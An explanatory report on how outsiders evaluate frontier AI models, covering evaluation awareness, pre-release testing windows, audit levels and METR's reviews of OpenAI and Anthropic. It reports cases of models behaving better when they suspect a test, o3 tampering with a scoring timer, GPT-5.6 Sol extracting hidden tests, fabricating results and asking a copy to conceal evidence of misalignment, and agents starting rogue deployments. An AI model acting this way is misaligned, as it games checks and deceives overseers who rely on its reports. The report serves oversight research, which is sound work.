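Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes good behavior hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute studied a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

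A hypothetical model always behaves well when it detects a test and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. If it detected the test in 10% of runs, it would behave well in 55% of all runs, and its chance of passing ten in a row would be 0.55^10, or about 0.25%. A model that always behaves well would be certain to pass, so ten clean runs would have a likelihood ratio of about 400 in favor of the well-behaved model.

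If the bad model suspected a test in 96% of runs, it would behave well in 98% of all runs and pass all ten about 82% of the time. The likelihood ratio would drop to about 1.2, so ten clean runs would raise a reader's belief that the model was well-behaved from 50% to only 55%.

This example assumes the worst case, since a model can consider that it is in a test and still act as it otherwise would. The evidence on how often awareness changes behavior is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, so a test can make a model look less safe than it is. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A wrong description shifted the results in the opposite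 direction from a correct one.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an outsider's experiment, found a worrying pattern in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when told it was being tested. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, the model cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work tentative because it took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single task.

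Even experts with much better access can disagree about why a model behaved well. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. Newer Claude models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

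Bad behavior is easier to interpret than good behavior. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating misbehavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

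Making tests more like ordinary use can reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, proposes taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and testing how a new model would respond. Outsiders would struggle to copy this method because the companies hold most of those conversations.

### What downloaded weights add

A tester with the weights knows exactly which model is answering. The weights file stays the same, and two testers can confirm that they have identical copies by comparing a short digital fingerprint computed from it. API customers have to trust the company about which model is answering, at least until there is a practical way to prove it.

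Testers who download a model's weights can also get around its safeguards. The weights don't include the filters that a company runs alongside its model, and testers can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Testing without these safeguards shows more accurately what a criminal could do with the same download.

Testers can also read all of the model's written reasoning, which some companies withhold from API users. Even a government body's access can vary by company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5.

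A model's written reasoning doesn't reveal everything, so being able to examine its internal calculations may matter most. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) reports that such an examination found signs that, in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. Researchers can also weaken the internal signal of this suspicion. When Anthropic did this to one of its models, misaligned behavior increased moderately, according to a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

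Only someone with access to a model's internals can run that experiment. Anthropic found that awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior. Anthropic does not release the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them to make their own estimate.

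Outsiders could also test an open-weight model, but it too may recognize that it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that this evaluation awareness rose in Chinese models within months from almost nothing to near American levels. One of the models tested, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, generated reasoning that described a scenario as probably fictional.

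Running a large model privately takes expensive hardware, and the weights don't show which safety tests the company ran or how long it spent on them. A company can also offer a version that differs from the weights it released, as Meta did on LMArena. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models private, so outsiders can't run tests that need the weights on the models that may pose the greatest danger.

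## How long models are tested before release

A testing window is the time between a tester's first access to a model and the model's release, or its internal deployment if that comes earlier. Outsiders need both dates to work out how long the window was. Testers can't complete tests that take weeks in a very short window, but a long window doesn't guarantee careful work, because they may make little use of it.

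A lab's own testing period usually differs from the one it gives outsiders, because staff can start testing a model while it is still training and outside evaluators tend to get access later. If an evaluator had two weeks, the lab may have had two months. Press reports sometimes give one figure for both groups, which makes it hard to tell which group had little time.

### Working out a window from outside

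To work out how long an outside evaluator had to test a model before release, a reader needs the date of first access, the version tested and the release date. The evaluator's own report is the best source for the first two. METR, for example, wrote that OpenAI gave it an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before releasing the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, so METR's access began around February 20.

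Readers sometimes have to combine several documents to work out how long a model was tested. OpenAI wrote in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that METR's work on the two models spanned 15 days. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates METR's report on them to April 16, 2025, the day OpenAI released them, so the work must have begun by April 2. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI also reported that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to o3 before release was "more than two weeks." The survey also offered "more than three weeks" as an option, so the longest access lasted between two and three weeks. Both figures come from OpenAI, but METR would have noticed if the 15-day figure were wrong.

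The release date can also be ambiguous. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners on June 26, 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government requested this limited preview so it could assess the model's capabilities, and that the public launch followed on July 9. OpenAI planned to continue testing during the preview. The testing window is 13 days longer if it ends at the public launch instead of the start of the preview.

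Two versions of a model can also share a name. On August 6 OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex, its coding tool (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026). The August version has its own testing window, which can't be inferred from the June and July dates.

Some models are not released to the public. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it decided against a general release, according to R&D World. Its testing window would have to end when staff or selected customers began using it, and outsiders seldom know when internal use began.

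The hardest date to find is when a company decided to release a model, which companies almost never publish. Test results matter most while they can still change that decision. Suppose a tester gets a model on June 1, executives approve the launch on June 5, and the public gets the model on June 21. Outsiders would see a window of 20 days, but anything the tester found after June 5 would have to reverse a decision that executives had already made. The best evidence about the date of such a decision comes from a leak about GPT-4o.

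### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

The usual point of comparison is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Testers had up to six months with it, according to a Financial Times investigation published two years later. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeats the investigation's claim that the tests revealed dangerous capabilities only after two months. That claim is the recollection of one unnamed person familiar with the work, and the Windows Central article doesn't specify the capabilities.

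If the recollection is right, a window of a few weeks would have ended before testers found them. A simple model shows how much the length could matter. Suppose testers have the same chance of finding a certain problem each day, and would take m days on average to find it. Then:

chance of finding it within t days = 1 − e^(−t ÷ m)

If finding a problem takes 60 days on average, testers would have an 11% chance of finding it in one week, 22% in 15 days and 95% in six months. The 60-day average is an assumption, since one discovery after two months can't establish it. GPT-4's testers also had to work out what to look for, so a team that already had suitable tests could probably find the same capabilities much faster today. But it might need just as long to recognize a new kind of danger.

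The evidence about GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is better. In a report on the one-week tests, reprinted by the Sun Journal, the Washington Post cited three people familiar with the matter who said that some safety staff had felt pressure to hurry through a new testing protocol to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. A representative of the company's preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed that they took place within a single week. The length of testing is fairly certain because critics and the company gave the same figure.

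They disagreed about whether a week was enough. The representative said it was, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had done dry runs in the weeks before and had scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, to start as soon as the model was ready. It had also warned the internal advisory group that reviews test results to expect little time for its review. A company spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

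Invitations to the launch party went out before testing began, which suggests that OpenAI's leaders had already decided to launch something in May, though perhaps not which version. According to the representative, executives agreed in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. If so, the results could have changed which version OpenAI launched, but the plan did not include delaying the launch.

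Two of GPT-4o's outside evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, assessed the model after its text version had launched, according to OpenAI's system card. METR dates its report to August 7, almost three months after that launch. OpenAI said it had done other external testing beforehand, and it held back some audio and video features while safety work continued. METR and Apollo's findings could have influenced those later features, but they came too late to affect the text version's release.

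### GPT-4.5 and o3

After the GPT-4o launch, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Washington Post that the company had committed to allowing more time for testing in future. The spokesperson didn't say how much more, so outsiders could not easily tell whether OpenAI kept the promise. The promise also covered only OpenAI's own testing process, so the company did not break it by giving METR a single week with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. However, that week did not suggest that outsiders were getting much more time.

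On April 11, 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time and resources it spent on safety tests. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to assess new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some evaluators got less than a week. One person testing o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

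Eight people's accounts are better evidence than one person's, particularly if the eight worked in different teams. But they were anonymous, and by "days" they could have meant three or thirteen. METR had 15 days with o3, but their account could still be true, because OpenAI may have given other testers less time or a later version.

METR criticized the time limit under its own name. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it evaluated o3 and o4-mini in "a relatively short time". METR had tried the models only with simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and expected that more elicitation could produce higher scores. METR relies on OpenAI for early access and had some reason to avoid annoying it, so its complaint deserves more weight than an anonymous one.

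Fifteen days were still enough for METR to catch o3 trying to cheat, which it did in roughly 1% of its attempts at tasks, according to OpenAI's summary. In one task, which was to make a piece of code run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for example by altering the timer. METR also estimated that o3 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, more than past trends had led it to expect. But METR could not rule out that o3 was hiding some of its abilities. It noticed no sign of this in the model's outputs, but such hiding would not necessarily have been visible there.

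OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it. That December, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited outside researchers to apply to test its next models. But the version of o3 that OpenAI released was different from the one it had announced. A company could truthfully say that people had been testing "o3" for months even if nobody had tested the released version for more than a few days.

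### Testing times on the public record

The clearest public figures on testing time are for OpenAI, because the main leaks were about that company. In the table, "none" means the named document contains no figure.

| Model and release | Length of testing | Version tested by outsiders | Who gave the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Up to six months | Early checkpoints | Unnamed people, through the Financial Times |
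| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for OpenAI's own tests; METR and Apollo followed the text launch | Not stated | Three unnamed people and an OpenAI representative |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR had access for one week | Earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3, April 2025 | METR's work took 15 days; some testers had only "days" | Earlier checkpoints, in METR's case | OpenAI; eight unnamed people |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | None in OpenAI's 2025 account of its outside testing | Early checkpoints | |
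| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 (preview) | None in METR's report | Final checkpoint, in METR's case | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None in OpenAI's safety overview | Not stated in the overview | |

OpenAI and METR described the testing of the three most recent models in the table in some detail, but not how long it took. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the subjects that outsiders tested in GPT-5, from hacking to planning laboratory work. METR (2026) lists the access it received to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final checkpoint and the model's full written reasoning. A company can also write the report that California's SB 53 requires without giving the dates of its tests.

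Companies sometimes report measures of effort other than testing time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before the model's release in April 2026. Many people therefore used the model early, but partners who try a model for ordinary work may never look for dangerous abilities. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI also said it had tested GPT-5.6's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release. This could mean more staff, more computing power or more attacks, so an outsider can't compare it with a number of days.

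Two other companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey question about outside testing of o3 and its competitors. Zhipu AI reported more than three weeks of continuous outside access, longer than OpenAI reported. But it wrote only that it "intended" to share the model with the evaluators, and it declined to name them, so nobody can check the claim with them. xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests of dangerous capabilities before release, which is easier to believe because a company gains little by inventing such an answer.

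### Whether automation makes up for less time

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

The formula used above for GPT-4 gives one way to think about this reply. Under that formula, a tester whose time falls from six months to 15 days needs to search 12 times as fast to have the same chance of finding a problem. Automation can easily achieve that for some tests. For example, OpenAI used a program to grade whether o3 refused harmful requests, and a company can run thousands of such tests at once if it has enough computers.

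According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and used automated attackers to look for new ones. It also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex. A person who spent ten minutes checking each task for misbehavior would need more than 9,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work.

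Tests that depend on people are harder to speed up. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked specialists to try biological scenarios of their own on a version of the model that did not refuse harmful requests. The specialists then judged how much the model would help a novice. More specialists can work in parallel, but each still needs time to think through a scenario and assess the answers.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on selected data, can also be slow. Testers use it to find out what a model could do if someone deliberately adapted it for harm, and this may require custom data and outside experts. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it did this kind of fine-tuning itself and had outsiders review the method. The review alone took several weeks and led OpenAI to change how it did the fine-tuning.

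Some problems appear only after a model has worked for a long time. annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) gives groups of models working together, long tasks and models with memory as examples. A lab can run many long tasks side by side, but a three-day window will still miss a problem that appears only after a week of continuous work. Models are getting faster, which helps a little. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes on tasks in a computer-use test, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

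Automated scores can also be quick to produce but slow to interpret. METR estimated the length of software task, measured by how long a person would need, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often cheated, so the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. It was about 11 hours if they counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Faster computers would have produced the figures sooner, but someone would still have had to decide which attempts were cheating and how to count them.

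Automated tests can also miss problems they weren't designed to catch. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please its users. OpenAI later wrote that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Running the same evaluations faster would not have revealed the problem.

A lab can run its tests at the same time, so the testing period must be at least as long as the slowest test the lab considers necessary. If a trial with experts takes three weeks and the lab has only one week, it must shorten the trial, start it on an earlier checkpoint or leave it out, even if every automated test finishes in an hour.

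This gives outsiders a partial way to check OpenAI's reply. If automation explains the shorter windows, system cards for recent models should still report the slow tests. But the Financial Times found that although OpenAI had committed to testing specially adapted versions of its models for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, it had done so only with older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini mentioned such a result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. OpenAI responded that fine-tuning was not a standard requirement and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. That may be a reasonable defense of its choice of tests, but it is different from the claim that automation did the same work in less time.

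### What tests of an early checkpoint show

A lab can give testers more time by letting them start before training ends, but they then examine an earlier version than the one the public gets. A former technical employee of OpenAI criticized this practice in the Financial Times, and OpenAI responded that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

The o3 system card shows how hard it can be to work out which checkpoints each group tested. OpenAI wrote that it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and final launch candidates, but that METR evaluated earlier checkpoints. Another group tested several near-final checkpoints for weaknesses in how the models handled images. OpenAI combined the results from those near-final checkpoints, so readers can't tell whether the last was safer or less safe than the others.

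An early test is better evidence of what the final model can do than of what it can't. If an early checkpoint can carry out a cyberattack, the final model probably can too, because further training usually preserves or improves such abilities. But the final model may also succeed where an early checkpoint failed, as a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview did in a simulated attack.

Early tests are less reliable for findings about behavior, which later training can improve or worsen. Labs often wait until late in development to train a model to refuse harmful requests, so an early checkpoint may help with something the released model would refuse. Later training can also introduce bad behavior that an early test could not have caught.

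If an evaluator such as METR tested an early checkpoint, it could run the same tasks on the public model to check whether the two versions are nearly identical, but small differences would be hard to detect. Suppose each version completes about half of 170 tasks, the number METR used for one OpenAI model in 2025. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between the scores is about 5.4 percentage points, so only a gap of roughly 11 points or more would be clear evidence of a real change.

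Early access is still useful for preparation. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used an earlier checkpoint's failed attempts to look for faults in the test. It found seven problematic tasks, and excluding them raised its estimate for the model from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Work like this doesn't depend much on which checkpoint the tester has. A team that has already spent a month with an earlier checkpoint therefore gets more out of a week with the final model than a team starting from nothing.

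### Why frequent releases don't prove that testing was short

Frequent releases can look like evidence of rushed testing. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* dates to November 18, 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, counted it as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. If the first release came at the start of that period and the fourth at the end, the average gap was two and a third weeks. But a lab doesn't have to finish testing one model before it starts on the next. The number of models in testing at any time is:

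models in testing = releases per week × weeks of testing per model

A lab that released models as often as Google and tested each for ten weeks would have about four in testing at once. It could do this with enough staff and computers, and testers could reuse much of their work if the models were variants of one another.

Frequent releases limit the effort available for each model if the testing team stays the same size. Suppose a lab has 30 full-time testers. If it releases a model every seven weeks, they can spend 210 person-weeks on each. If it releases one every two and a third weeks, they can spend only 70, even if the lab tests several models at once and gives each a ten-week window. To judge whether a lab that releases often is testing each model less, an outsider would therefore need to know when testing started, how many people do it, and how much of their work automation has replaced.

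Slow releases can be just as misleading, because the length of a delay doesn't show how much of it went into testing. According to The Next Web, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra earlier in 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. The company may have used the extra time for more tests, but it also strengthened the model's safeguards and its own internal security before the launch.

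## Reviews by outside evaluators with limited access

When an evaluator works under an agreement with a lab, what it can conclude depends on what the lab lets it see. The best-documented examples come from METR, whose *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models. METR worked with the developers on 12 of them. The other three cover Chinese models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models.

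### What each kind of access can show

An evaluator with only public API access has to test the model with its safeguards on. Under an agreement, the lab can provide a version without those safeguards for measuring dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's raw reasoning can reveal how it reached an answer, including whether it cheated. But if the lab penalized the model during training for writing about misbehavior, the model may have learned to leave such thoughts out. An evaluator can't tell from the reasoning whether this happened, so it has to ask the lab. METR does this with an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that the lab confirms or denies. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the checklist METR sent to Anthropic. Among other things, METR asked whether training had penalized the model's written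 reasoning, and whether the model had ever deliberately done badly on a test.

Anthropic's answers are confidential, but METR disclosed that one of them needed correcting. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. METR would have struggled to discover this by testing the model, and Anthropic might not have looked again if nobody had asked.

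Internal documents, such as incident reports and records of decisions, can show whether a lab followed its own procedures. Documents that staff wrote before a review began are harder to tailor to the reviewer than answers written for the review. Interviews can show whether people work the way the documents describe. METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

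One interview is weak evidence. If a share q of the employees who know about a subject would contradict the company's account, then:

chance that n interviews reveal no contradiction = (1 − q)^n

If one in five employees would contradict the company's account, an evaluator who interviews one employee has an 80% chance of missing the problem, while one who interviews ten has an 11% chance. These figures assume that the evaluator picks employees at random and that they speak freely. Volunteers may be more comfortable with the company's account than their colleagues are.

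### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues call their grades for audits AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Example of a finding | What auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | API access to several versions, raw reasoning, some documents | No evidence in three weeks of testing that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practices that differ from the documents; concealment |
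| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to model internals, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews | Auditors reproduced the lab's test results and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | The lab has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
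| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | The lab kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and compare release records with what staff tell them. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but they still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

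AAL-3 auditors rely on much less of that trust. They review major decisions as the lab makes them, and someone other than the lab has to pay them. AAL-4 borrows methods from arms control verification. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers who report hidden computing power, and destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think governments may eventually need this level of confidence to verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

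The January 2026 paper says that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and could reach AAL-2 by the middle of the year. The two higher levels might become possible in 2027, it says, but only with significant investment. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, which would gain a larger role under this plan. But the paper acknowledges that an AAL-1 audit goes out of date quickly and reveals little about the rest of the company.

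### Checking whether a lab follows its own framework

An outsider can also review whether a lab keeps the promises in its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains how such a review could work. It distinguishes compliance from adequacy, which is whether the framework would keep risk low enough. A lab could comply fully with a framework that requires very little.

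The reviewer would first turn each promise into yes-or-no questions that someone can check. For example, if a lab promises to keep its safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release, the reviewer might ask whether two named employees monitor the safety case and whether staff review the threats every quarter. The reviewer would then check the answers to a random selection of these questions.

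Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers:

- **Structural:** organization charts, board minutes and public statements, which show how the company intends to govern safety.
- **Procedural:** internal reports and approval emails, which show whether the company has set up the processes it promised.
- **Operational:** staff interviews and attendance at meetings, which show how people apply those processes.
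- **Technical:** test results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests, which show what the models and safeguards actually do.

No single type of firm has all the skills this work requires. The big accounting firms have long experience with compliance reviews but know little about frontier AI. METR and Apollo know the models but had never done a compliance review when the paper came out. The paper therefore suggests combining the two types.

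Two companies could both say they had passed a review and mean very different things. In the most minimal version the paper describes, an accounting firm looks only at structural evidence and the lab announces that a review took place. Nearly any lab with well-organized records could do this. In the most comprehensive version, reviewers use all four tiers every year, and the lab publishes a summary report and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

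Vague promises limit even a thorough reviewer. Anthropic's framework in 2025, for example, stated only that the company "may" seek outside advice before final decisions. Employees may also withhold information from the reviewer because they fear retaliation or would gain financially from a model's release. A reviewer who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to compliance reviews. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic kept an annual outside review of its main procedural commitments when it rewrote its policy in 2026. But the new policy requires outside review of a risk report only in narrow circumstances. Under the version adopted in July 2026, the report must cover a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic's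 leaders or governing bodies must judge that the report's redactions stop readers from properly assessing the risk, before outside review is required.

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of those governing bodies, has been able to request a review in other cases. It had not requested one for the August 2026 risk report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

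METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, was close to an AAL-1 audit. METR tested the model through an API and relied on OpenAI for other information. As the previous section described, METR's estimate of how long a task Sol could complete depended heavily on how it counted cheating.

METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would be graded on. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting estimate of 71 hours had a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

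METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, and that it did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion depended partly on the lab's own figures.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve what METR published. METR wrote that OpenAI had informally agreed to check only for confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions or tone after the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

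OpenAI did let METR publish unflattering findings. Besides the cheating, METR reported that Sol had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment, an incident that OpenAI itself had disclosed to METR. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. These disclosures show that OpenAI was willing to accept some criticism, but not how it would have reacted to a finding that threatened the launch.

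METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behavior, because a company that catches these problems would probably catch worse ones too. But if future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that evaluators can't rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the lab's internal systems.

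### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

When METR reviews a risk report, it judges the lab's argument as well as the model. It reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments between October 2025 and May 2026, and each time it agreed that the risk was low but found weaknesses in the reasoning.

The October 2025 review covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's main objection was that the models might pursue bad goals without writing about them in their reasoning. A draft of the review listed 23 issues, but the published version listed 12, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response.

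METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, completed in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk was "very low but not negligible". However, it doubted that Anthropic's tests would have caught a model that was hiding bad goals, because Opus 4.6 might have recognized the tests as artificial. METR also learned privately that one of Anthropic's sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This was slightly reassuring about the model but made METR somewhat more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the other experiments.

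METR's most critical review, in May 2026, covered Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were no longer informative because the model was too good at them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if staff made modest improvements to its tools.

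METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several problems with the survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so even if all 16 had chosen it, each could have believed the chance was 40%, which is far from very low. Employees also learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, which may have influenced their answers.

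Five of the 16 had at first given a more worrying answer. Three thought the model would probably be able to replace a junior researcher within three months, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted the five to clarify their answers, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

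METR had missed this error two months earlier, in its March review. It criticized Anthropic's description of the same survey but accepted that all five people had changed their answers. It learned otherwise only when Anthropic sent it more detail. Even then, METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not check for itself whether Anthropic had pressured the employees.

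In the summary of its original May review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. A reviewer deciding before release would not have had the evidence from public use and would have had to depend more on the survey.

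### Why labs keep information confidential

Anthropic's policy lists four main reasons for redacting a risk report: to comply with the law, to protect trade secrets, to avoid helping people cause harm, and to protect privacy. Brundage and colleagues write that at least two frontier labs have had research secrets stolen. Reviewers can also misuse what they learn. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data.

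A lab could also use these reasons to hide something embarrassing. A reviewer with the full text can tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable, as METR did in its first two reviews of Anthropic. The redactions in the October report covered details such as how Anthropic trained its models and filtered their data, which METR agreed could plausibly help competitors.

The March report had five redactions. METR accepted all of them, though it thought Anthropic had labeled one imprecisely and could have published part of another with little downside. These complaints are minor, so the redactions probably didn't hide anything that would have changed METR's verdict. But METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published other information that it had shared privately but left out of the report, and a lab doesn't have to mark such omissions as redactions.

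Better technology could reduce the conflict between access and secrecy. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of secure hardware that protects both the lab's model and the evaluator's tests. The trial involved Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. So far the hardware has worked only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a broader assessment that covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report examines the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Agents are models that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing and running code. METR assessed each company during a fixed period instead of waiting for it to release a model, so the report could cover unreleased models.

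Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what confidential information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, sent the companies a draft a week before publication, and made minor edits in response to their comments. The companies had no right to approve the text, so METR had more freedom in this respect than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol a month later.

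METR asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of them runs without human knowledge or permission. It organized the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down, though it expected that to become substantially easier in the coming months.

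METR listed several limits on how much readers should rely on the exercise:

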